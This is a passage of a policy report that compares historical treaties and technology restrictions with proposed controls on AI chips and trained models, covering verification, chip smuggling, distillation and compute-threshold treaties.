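In this example, preparation is worth more than the delay itself, and it can justify a restriction that would otherwise do net harm. The sum should include only preparations that people would not have made anyway. The formula also assumes that the harm is the same every year. If the danger is instead a single disaster, such as a terrorist attack that will happen as soon as somebody can carry it out, a delay without preparation only postpones it.

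Two works about artificial intelligence reach the same conclusion without the arithmetic. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restricting who develops a technology and how it spreads becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper therefore recommends that societies also work on reducing the harm a technology does once it has spread. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She favours limited efforts to lengthen this buffer, but thinks that trying to restrict access indefinitely would be ineffective and bad for freedom.

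The value of past delays varied accordingly. A game publisher profits from a few weeks of protection even though nobody uses that time to prepare for anything. The 2015 limits on Iran were useful because they gave other governments longer to react to a breach. The encryption controls allowed extra years of easy eavesdropping, but they also led to lost sales and to weak export modes that remained after the rules ended. It is hard to say whether the benefit outweighed the harm because the value of the intercepted messages is secret.

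How long a delay can last depends partly on what is being restricted. Toner distinguishes restrictions on the frontier, meaning the largest and most expensive systems of the day, from restrictions on a fixed capability. A fixed capability usually gets cheaper, so the number of people to watch keeps growing. She contrasts this with nuclear weapons, since the amount of uranium a bomb needs has not kept shrinking. She is right about the uranium, but enrichment plants have shrunk enormously, so the nuclear case is closer to her fixed-capability problem than she allows.

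## Do the same conditions explain other restrictions?

Researchers have compiled collections of treaties, wars and weapons that are much larger than this report's set of five cases. None of them scored their cases on the five conditions used here, but their evidence is relevant to most of those conditions.

### Do most treaties achieve their aims?

In 2022, Poirier, Hoffman and their colleagues published the first attempt to pool the statistical evidence across the whole of international law, which Poirier and Hoffman summarise in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. They borrowed a method from medicine, where researchers combine many trials of the same drug. Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects in numbers. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine,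 and the team analysed 53 treaties.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. The team found no measurable progress from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design choice associated with better results was an enforcement mechanism, which lets a court, committee or other authority impose a specific penalty, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated among a handful of countries also seemed to do better than those with hundreds of signatories.

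The finding on transparency fits the five cases. Inspectors caught North Korea, and scientists have been measuring unexplained HFC-23 for a decade, but exposure alone ended neither problem. The finding on enforcement fits less well than it seems to, because the team recorded the penalties a treaty provided for, while the enforcement score used here reflects what happened to violators. The American law protecting DVD locks provides for prison, so it would rate as strong by the team's measure.

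The pooling also has weaknesses. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and migration, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. An effect of 20 with a standard error of 10 and an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1 both give z = 2, although the first is a hundred times as large. The pooled results are therefore better evidence of whether treaties had any effect than of how large it was. Researchers also have few non-members to compare with members when nearly every country has joined a treaty, as with the Montreal Protocol.

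Governments choose which treaties to join, which can distort the results. The team found that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed it for diplomatic rewards while facing few consequences for breaking it. The result on enforcement has the same problem. Governments that already plan to comply have less reason to object to penalties, so treaties with penalties may look more effective than they are.

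Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. A likely reason is that a country that breaks a trade deal by raising its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs, even without a court order.

### Fear of the same in return

The best evidence on retaliation in kind comes from the laws of war. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* draws on a study by James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. According to Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War*, Morrow divided each war into pairs of opponents, such as Germany and the United States. For each pair, he scored how well both sides obeyed the rules on nine subjects, including the treatment of prisoners and civilians.

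When one side broke a rule, the other almost always broke it too. If both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, they showed more restraint, but they also retaliated more when restraint failed. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), an earlier article from the same project, reports that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, while ratification made no difference to other governments' compliance. *Conclusion*, the last chapter of Morrow (2014), reports that autocracies responded only to the threat of retaliation and often did not fear it.

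Posner writes in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy* that a government obeys a rule when the enemy's retaliation would outweigh any temporary gain from breaking it. This is close to the condition in Coe and Vaynman's model, with retaliation in place of the lost reward.

Chilton's clearest illustration is Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War. About 4% of captured soldiers from the Western powers died in German camps (about 100,000), compared with 57% of captured Soviet soldiers (more than 3 million). Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaty on prisoners, while the Soviet Union had not. But this is a poor test of whether ratification matters, because Nazi leaders regarded Slavs as subhuman and planned for millions of them to starve. Germany was not restrained even though the Soviet Union could retaliate against the German prisoners it held.

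Morrow's more useful finding is that compliance was worst on rules any soldier could break, such as the ban on killing prisoners, and best on chemical and biological weapons, which commanders could keep under close control. The five cases could not show whether restrictions weakened because many people could break them or because the technology was easy to copy. But a soldier who shoots a prisoner does not give anyone else the means to do it. Restrictions therefore seem to weaken when many people can break them, even without copying, though the rules on gas may also have held because gas was less useful than rifles.

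These data are limited because they end in 1991, and most wars since then have been fought within countries. The laws of war are also easier to monitor than most technology restrictions, since an army usually learns quickly when the enemy has used gas against it. Chilton found Morrow's statistical tests hard to follow.

Retaliation in kind protects only those who can retaliate. Scharre and Lamberth point out that in the Second World War Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas but never used it against powers that could respond with gas. Retaliation in kind is also useless against some violations. If a country secretly makes CFCs, other governments gain nothing by making them too, because the damage to the ozone layer falls on everyone. Chilton notes that Morrow's theory has difficulty explaining climate and human rights treaties for similar reasons.

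### Telling a weapon from a civilian product

Verifiability depends partly on whether inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Two political scientists sorted 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can make this distinction and by how widely armed forces and industry use each technology. Some technologies changed category over time, so the study has 29 cases.

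| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Satellites until 1970 and long-range missiles since then (2 cases). The superpowers reached agreements. | Warships, aircraft, artillery and others (16 cases). Many agreements relied on spying or on tightly limited inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear, chemical and others (6 cases). Governments accepted intrusive inspections or banned only what they could see. | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and satellites since 1970 (5 cases). Almost no agreements. |

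Long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s both countries kept their missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in 1972.

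Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for that agreement. A 1971 American intelligence report instead emphasised that the rockets and their launch sites had become physically different. Both changes probably helped, since a government has to be able to see the difference between a silo and a launch pad to make use of it.

By the 1970s, the same spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or wreck it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could reveal too much about other American space systems.

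Although the talks failed, both countries cancelled their anti-satellite programmes in the 1980s without an agreement, according to Scharre and Lamberth. Several countries have destroyed satellites in tests since then, but a collection of agreements still leaves out this earlier restraint, so it underestimates how often states hold back.

The sorting helps explain why governments accept nuclear inspections. Nuclear plants are hard to classify as peaceful or military, but they are separate from the rest of a country's forces, so inspectors learn little else by visiting them. The sorting fits the ozone treaty less well. CFCs were used throughout the economy, but negotiators restricted the chemical itself, so they didn't have to tell good uses from bad. That approach removes much of the need for inspectors to judge intentions, but it also means giving up the legitimate uses.

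The two researchers scored both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, which makes it easier for the scores to match. They also left out components and supporting technologies, such as microprocessors and encryption, because these are not weapons on their own. Most of the excluded technologies would have been in the category with the worst prospects, but governments have also had little reason to negotiate over them.

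### Does outside supervision help?

Between 1919 and 2015, rival governments made at least 22 agreements that limited conventional forces in Europe. By one assessment, 13 succeeded, five partly succeeded and four failed. In some agreements, the parties gave an outside body substantial power to monitor or enforce the terms. For example, UN peacekeepers have patrolled a buffer zone in Cyprus.

| | Succeeded | Partly succeeded | Failed |
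|---|---|---|---|
| Outside body with substantial powers | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| No such body | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Eight of the ten agreements with supervision succeeded, compared with five of the twelve without it. If supervision made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear by chance about 8% of the time. The least successful agreements were those in which rival great powers capped their total forces without a supervising body or a demilitarised zone. None of these four fully succeeded, including a 1990 treaty on tanks, aircraft and other conventional forces in Europe.

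This seems to contradict Poirier and Hoffman, who found no benefit from oversight, but peacekeepers who stand between two armies can do more than a committee that reads governments' reports. Some supervisors had also won a war and could force the loser to comply, as the Allies did in Germany after 1945.

Success is defined more loosely here than in the rest of this comparison, because it depends partly on whether the parties later went to war. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles counts as only a partial success, although both sides destroyed all the missiles it covered. The agreements on Kosovo in 1999, Georgia in 2008 and eastern Ukraine in 2015 have the same scores on all four conditions in the dataset, yet the Ukraine agreement broke down into the largest European war since 1945. Russia was satisfied with what it held in Georgia but wanted much more in Ukraine, and none of the four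 conditions measures how badly a party wants to break the agreement.

### Do restrictions hold only for weapons nobody needs?

That desire is central to Scharre and Lamberth's account. They compared attempts at arms control from ancient India to the present and divided the influences on success into desirability and feasibility.

Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against its horribleness, meaning the suffering, civilian deaths or instability it causes. Feasibility has four parts:

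- States must agree clearly on what they are giving up.
- They must be able to comply in practice.
- They must be able to see whether others comply.
- Few enough countries must be needed for the agreement to work.

They conclude that many successful restrictions involve weapons that are not particularly effective. Their main comparison is between chemical and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but the states that have them keep them because they are so valuable, while nearly every state has given up chemical weapons.

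This agrees with the five cases, although it is easy to judge a weapon useless once everyone has given it up. Scharre and Lamberth's own evidence on gas shows that the rule has exceptions. Gas is militarily useful because it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which restrict their vision and breathing and make it harder to aim.

There was clearer demand for blinding lasers before they were restricted than there was for cloning. By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a laser weapon that could damage eyes at long range, and the US Army had been developing one that could do the same. That October governments adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. The US Army cancelled its weapon, and no army is known to have fielded a blinding laser since.

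The ban on blinding lasers has lasted without the usual supports, since the protocol has no inspections and many countries can build powerful lasers. The best explanation is that armies can still use lasers to dazzle enemy soldiers temporarily, and can also shoot them. Scharre and Lamberth find it unclear why blinding a soldier is worse than killing one, but armies lost little by accepting the distinction.

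The five conditions leave out the clarity of a rule, which matters most in wartime. Before both world wars, governments tried to allow submarines but require them to warn merchant ships and rescue the crews before sinking the ships. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning was vulnerable to even a lightly armed ship, so the rule broke down in both wars. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany bombed only military targets. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint ended. An outright ban leaves less room for such mistakes.

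But even a clear ban can lose members when a weapon becomes useful again. In 1997 governments replaced a set of ineffective rules on where to lay landmines with a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, and by 2022 members had destroyed over 53 million of them. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The ban's wording had not changed when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, left the treaty in the winter of 2025–26. They left because they saw a greater threat from Russia after it invaded Ukraine.

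### Biological weapons, a ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspection system. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia now has one.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official sponsors, and it expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to be doing civilian research. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. A senior Soviet biologist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme.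 President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed, but no country imposed a serious penalty.

Negotiators spent six years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose secrets belonging to drug companies and defence laboratories. The sorting of technologies predicts this difficulty for biotechnology, where the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons and is found in thousands of ordinary buildings.

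Scharre and Lamberth still count the treaty as generally successful. No state is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale in war since Japan did so in China during the Second World War, and few are suspected of having programmes. But the number of known violators is a minimum, because a programme employing tens of thousands of people went unproven for nearly two decades, and a small one could easily go unnoticed today.

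Surprisingly, the Soviet violation did not make the treaty collapse. The United States accused the Soviet Union of cheating throughout the 1980s but did not restart its own weapons programme. President Richard Nixon had closed it in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Biological weapons are also hard to aim and can spread to the attacker's own side, so a country threatened with them has better responses than making its own.

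### Britain's textile machines

In the eighteenth century Britain tried to keep to itself the machines that had made it the leading textile producer. Parliament banned the recruitment of skilled workers to go abroad in 1719 and, in a series of laws from 1750 onwards, the export of textile tools and machinery. The law of 1774 covered cotton. Recruiters and exporters faced large fines and up to a year in prison.

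Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771. By 1784 a German merchant, Johann Gottfried Brügelmann, was running a copy near Düsseldorf, also named Cromford. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, sailed for New York without telling the authorities his trade. Within about a year he had rebuilt the machines in Rhode Island from memory, without drawings. Other workers did the same in France and Belgium, and smugglers shipped machines in parts under false labels.

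Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824 and ended the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. By then foreign workshops were making their own machines, so the ban was costing British machine makers sales. Cotton manufacturers wanted to keep the ban to stop foreign competitors from getting the best equipment. American software companies made much the same complaint as the machine makers when they lobbied against encryption controls.

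Unlike copies of software, each machine had to be built from wood and iron. Britain's ban still failed in much the same way as controls on software, because the scarce input was knowledge, and thousands of workers had it. The ban may have gained Britain some years, but it is hard to say how many, because wars, high wages and a shortage of mechanics also slowed the spread of the machines.

### Battleships

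The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which worked without inspectors, looks like the opposite case. Only five countries signed it, and only a few shipyards in the world could build battleships. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships and similar large ships, and France and Italy 1.75 tons each, for every five tons allowed to Britain or the United States.

Governments could count each other's ships and guns, but not weigh the ships. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* docked at Gibraltar for repairs, and the British discovered that it was well over the legal weight limit. Such cheating did much less damage than Japan's open departure. Japan had long resented its smaller share, and at the start of 1936 it walked out of talks on renewing the limits. The remaining powers replaced the limits, which had lasted 14 years, with new ones that let them build larger ships if Japan did.

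The table scores these four restrictions with the cut-offs used for the original five cases.

| | Biological weapons (1972) | Textile machinery (1774) | Large warships (1922) | Blinding lasers (1995) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Number of capable actors | Middling | High | Low | Middling |
| Physical chokepoint | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Enforcement | Low | Low | Low | Unknown |
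| Value of defecting | Middling | High | High | Low |
| Did it last? | Mostly, with one enormous breach | No | For 14 years | Yes, as far as anyone knows |

In the first five cases, the number of capable actors correctly separated the restrictions that lasted from those that collapsed. It also predicts the failure of the machinery ban, but not the collapse of the warship limits. The warship limits had the fewest capable actors, the best verifiability and the strongest chokepoint, yet they collapsed sooner than the ban on biological weapons, which had none of those advantages.

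Restrictions differ in how much one country's departure or violation affects the others. Once Japan was free to build battleships, its rivals could not safely keep to their own limits. By contrast, the ban on biological weapons could survive a violation by one of the world's two strongest powers because the others did not need to copy the violation. If any of five members can end a treaty by leaving, and each has a 4% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that the treaty lasts 14 years is 0.96⁷⁰, or about 6%. With two members, the chance is about 32%, which is better but still low.

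### Who does the punishing?

The wider evidence agrees with the five cases about value and mostly agrees about numbers, but it is less clear about enforcement. The laser protocol and the Washington treaty lacked the kind of enforcement mechanism that Poirier and Hoffman found helpful, and the biological weapons ban had only a complaint procedure. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an agreement's legal status makes little or no difference, because states hold back out of fear of how the other side will respond.

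These findings fit together if the need for formal penalties depends on whether the other parties can respond in kind. In a tariff dispute or an arms race, the threat of retaliation deters cheating without any court. When the violator pollutes the air, mistreats its own citizens or copies a film, the other parties cannot respond in kind, so the restriction needs a different penalty, such as the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with countries outside the treaty. Nuclear weapons fall in between. A country that builds a bomb may provoke a neighbour to build one, as India did with Pakistan, but most of the pressure on it comes from the United States and other powers that already have the bomb.

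The enforcement score used here doesn't capture this kind of deterrence. The Washington treaty scores low on enforcement, although for 14 years each navy held back from building partly because it knew the others would start if it did.

Outside penalties are also less predictable than retaliation in kind. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure* (2025) pooled 37 studies of economic sanctions published between 1985 and 2018. Scholars still disagree about how the success of sanctions depends on trade between the two countries, their earlier relations and how long the sanctions last. Miller's argument about nuclear sanctions suggests that they disagree partly because studies of sanctions already in force leave out cases where the threat alone was enough.

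## How do limits on AI chips and AI models compare on these conditions?

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips and adjusting the numbers in the model, called weights, until it performs well. Proposals to limit AI mostly target either the chips or the finished models. Defecting from a limit on chips means obtaining large numbers of advanced ones without permission, while defecting from a limit on models means obtaining one that its developer or a government wants to withhold, or building a close imitation. The table shows scores for both as of late 2026, using the same cut-offs as before.

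| | Advanced chips | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Middling | Low |
| Number of capable actors | Low | High |
| Physical chokepoint | High | Low |
| Enforcement | Middling | Low |
| Value of defecting | High | High |

AI chips now have the same five scores that fissile material had in 1970, and AI models have the same scores that DRM had in 1998. These matches are rough because each score covers a wide range, and some of the chip scores may not last.

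### Who can make the chips?

TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominate the manufacture of the most advanced processors. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world made chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The finest circuits also require machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

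The US government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. ASML cannot sell its extreme ultraviolet machines there either. Estimates of how much these limits hold China back vary widely. Ansari cites one assessment that China is years, if not decades, from supplying itself, and another that its newest chips are approaching recent Western designs. In a game-theoretic model that Ansari also describes, very strict controls can backfire by pushing the rival to build its own industry faster, while lax ones encourage evasion.

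### What could inspectors check?

Large training sites are hard to hide. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor generates, and its heat shows up in infrared images. It is much harder to find out what the chips inside are doing. Ansari rated 20 proposed hardware controls by how close they are to working. Six of them show the range:

| Method | How it would work | Readiness |
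|---|---|---|
| Monitoring power and heat | Finds large sites, but cannot tell AI training from, say, climate simulation | Ready for finding sites |
| Visiting data centres | Inspectors examine the machines, but cannot be there all the time | Ready |
| Classifying workloads | Software recognises training from patterns of power and network use | Ready where the operator cooperates |
| Checking location | A trusted server times how quickly a chip replies | Close |
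| Metering chips | A tamper-resistant counter records how much computing a chip has done | Needs research |
| Switching chips off | A chip stops working unless the authorities renew its licence | Needs research |

Software for classifying workloads has reached 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who are trying to fool it.

The location check relies on the speed of light. Light takes about 15 milliseconds to cover the 4,500 km between Singapore and Beijing, so a chip in Beijing cannot answer a server in Singapore in less than 30 milliseconds. If a reply arrives within 5 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is at most 750 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

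The methods that an international treaty would need most are the least developed. Chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop meters and similar controls, and about four more years to get them into enough chips. Ansari thinks these controls need not be unbreakable, as it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors could find later. A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the lock on one chip, but doing the same to thousands would be implausibly expensive.

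Baker (2023) reviewed the nuclear record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and was cautiously optimistic. The strongest inspection system for each kind of nuclear agreement has had no known major failure, and governments have accepted very intrusive measures. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and New START inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design.

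Baker concluded that checking AI chips could become no harder than nuclear verification if governments prepared in two ways. First, they would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's data or models, much as the factory sensor used under the 1987 missile treaty revealed nothing about permitted missiles. Second, they would need to start a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand quickly, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

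The nuclear record is more limited than it sounds. By Baker's own account, the Additional Protocol, the strongest set of nuclear inspection powers, has barely been tested against secret plants, and Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while the protocol applied to it. Baker also assumes that governments have agreed on a rule. Iran's refusal to let inspectors back since 2025 is a political problem that better measuring equipment would not have solved.

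### Smuggled chips and rented ones

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Nvidia is the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had never before acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips into China. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

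Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centres and cloud companies. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang believed that restricted chips were diverted after that first sale. He said Nvidia had not sold them to any customer that it believed would divert them. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting profits for years by putting national security at risk.

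Nobody knows how many restricted chips have been smuggled into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The largest training clusters that year had about 100,000 chips, so 140,000 would be a serious breach if most of them went to a few developers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors do punish some smugglers, but probably only a small share.

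A developer can also rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chair, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. No chip crosses China's border, so customs officers have nothing to find. The cloud company knows who its customer is, but Nvidia may not. Huang called knowing the end user "a real problem for the world, for us".

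Nvidia has developed a voluntary system called Fleet Intelligence to help identify where its chips are, but Huang told the senators that not every customer or country would necessarily accept it. The Clipper chip was also voluntary and had the same weakness.

The limits on AI chips keep changing. In April 2025 the US government blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier rules, and then allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Huang argued at the hearing that American companies should be able to sell older generations abroad if the government permits it, and Senator Katie Britt called this "totally unacceptable". The 40-bit rule for exported software was a similar compromise, and it lasted until customers abroad needed stronger encryption.

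### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. The same differences between AI and nuclear technology come up repeatedly. AI is mostly software, private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than international institutions do. Governments also disagree about the danger of AI, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone what a nuclear bomb could do.

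Comparing chips with fissile material avoids the first of these problems, because a chip is a physical object. But chips emit no radiation and shed no identifiable particles, so an inspector cannot swab a room to learn what was once kept there. Chips are easier to count, though, since a register of numbered chips should exactly match the chips on hand, while a reprocessing plant's accounts don't match its material exactly.

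A more serious difference is that AI chips have many civilian uses. Uranium enriched to 90% has few, so finding it in the wrong place is strong evidence of a violation. The chips that could train a forbidden model are also used to forecast the weather and answer customers' questions. AI chips are hard to tell apart by purpose and have many uses, a combination for which Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements when they studied weapons.

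Hatz also reports a warning from researchers who favour controlling chips that publishing a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. A country that buys smuggled uranium gets only that uranium, but once a company has trained a model on its chips and released the weights, anyone can use the model, even on much weaker hardware.

Hatz still defends the nuclear analogy, arguing that it can show what to avoid even if it doesn't supply a template. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Chips that foreign officials can switch off remotely would invite the same objection. The IAEA can ask a government to open a reactor to inspectors but cannot shut the reactor down, and Ansari expects many countries to find a shutdown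 power over their computers unacceptable.

### Can a developer keep a model back?

Some companies publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, change and run them. Nobody can recall an open-weight model or force its users to install a correction. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training that changes a model, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. Regulators would find it impractical to track everyone doing it.

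Other companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell only the answers. A rival can still send the stronger model many questions, save the replies, including any reasoning the model shows, and train its own model to produce similar ones. This technique is called distillation, and developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Like a film studio, the seller cannot serve paying customers without giving them the thing it wants to protect.

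In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the firms extracted billions of tokens, or short pieces of text, in millions of requests. They say the firms got round rules barring users in China by using resellers known as "transfer stations" and switching automatically to another route when a company blocked them. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they call it the core of these firms' strategy and say it greatly shortened development and cut costs.

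The advisory imposes no penalty on the firms for breaking the American companies' terms of use. It asks American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. Altered answers could mislead honest customers who are wrongly flagged.

Distillation may be only one of several reasons for these firms' progress. The advisory's request counts show that the companies collected a great many answers, but not how much those answers improved their models. Some of its dates also don't fit. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions.

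### Is this encryption again?

Once a model is published, free copies can spread worldwide, as they did with PGP. Developers in several countries can also build their own models, as foreign programmers could write their own encryption.

The encryption program PGP was written by one programmer and ran on any personal computer. The largest open-weight models need a server with several expensive chips, though small ones run on a laptop, and training a leading model costs far more than an individual could pay. Controls on chips therefore slow both the creation of models and some of their use, which encryption controls had no way to do with programs like PGP. A distilled model is also usually weaker than the original, whereas a copy of an encryption program works just as well.

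Nvidia, like the software companies of the 1990s, wants looser rules because the current ones cost it sales. Like film studios, the companies that build leading models lose money when someone imitates their product, and they want the government to stop it. Companies that publish their models' weights want the government to allow it. If the DVD is any guide, rules against distillation could last a long time with the support of the companies they protect, whether or not they stop many people.

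### Limit what AI does, or how much computing goes into it?

Lamberth and Scharre give three reasons why AI will be hard to control. It is a general-purpose technology, so many countries would have to agree and much of the work happens in private companies. It is still emerging, so governments unsure of its military value will probably want to keep their options open. And compliance is hard to verify, as with any software. They compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century governments declaring "No industrialization". They think governments have a better chance of restricting particular military uses, and they suggest limiting computing hardware as one way to verify compliance.

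Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further. They want to stop anyone from building an AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft treaty limits training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations involved:

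| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

Under the proposed limits, nobody would be allowed to train another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, though people could go on using existing models. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips through sales records, intelligence, power data and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the few plants that make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites.

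The two proposals partly address different questions. Lamberth and Scharre mostly ask whether armies can agree not to use AI in certain ways, and a rule on use is hard to verify because a soldier can change the software in a moment. A rule on training is easier to check because a very large training run needs thousands of chips for weeks. Lamberth and Scharre's objections about private companies and the number of countries still apply to the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. The two great powers would have to persuade or pressure almost every other government, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by those two alone would hold for only a couple of years before someone else caught up. They also accept that the political will does not yet exist.

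The limit of 16 chips would slow a violator considerably. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If the chips run at half that speed on average, 16 of them need about two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations. But these unmonitored chips would need only a week to reach 10²², the level at which monitoring is supposed to begin.

A hundred such clusters working together could do 10²⁴ operations in a week, using chips worth about $50 million. This used to be impractical because chips in a training run had to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. Ansari describes startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet connections. One system had to synchronise its machines only every 38 minutes. Those models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the method can scale to the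 largest ones.

### What cheaper training does to the chokepoint

Chips are a chokepoint only while dangerous models need a lot of them. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. If the trend continues, the time until a model fits under a limit is

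t = h × log₂(C / L)

where h is the halving time, C is the computing that the model takes today and L is the limit. For a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, the draft treaty's two limits give these results:

| Halving time | Fits under 10²⁴ | Fits under 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.8 years | 5.5 years |
| 8 months | 4.4 years | 8.9 years |
| 14 months | 7.8 years | 15.5 years |

On the middle estimate, developers could train today's large models under the ban within four and a half years. Chip meters would take five and a half to eight years to develop and install, by estimates Ansari cites. The halving might slow under a treaty, because researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments. Distillation could shorten the four and a half years, because a company could train a very large model, never sell it and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below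 the limit.

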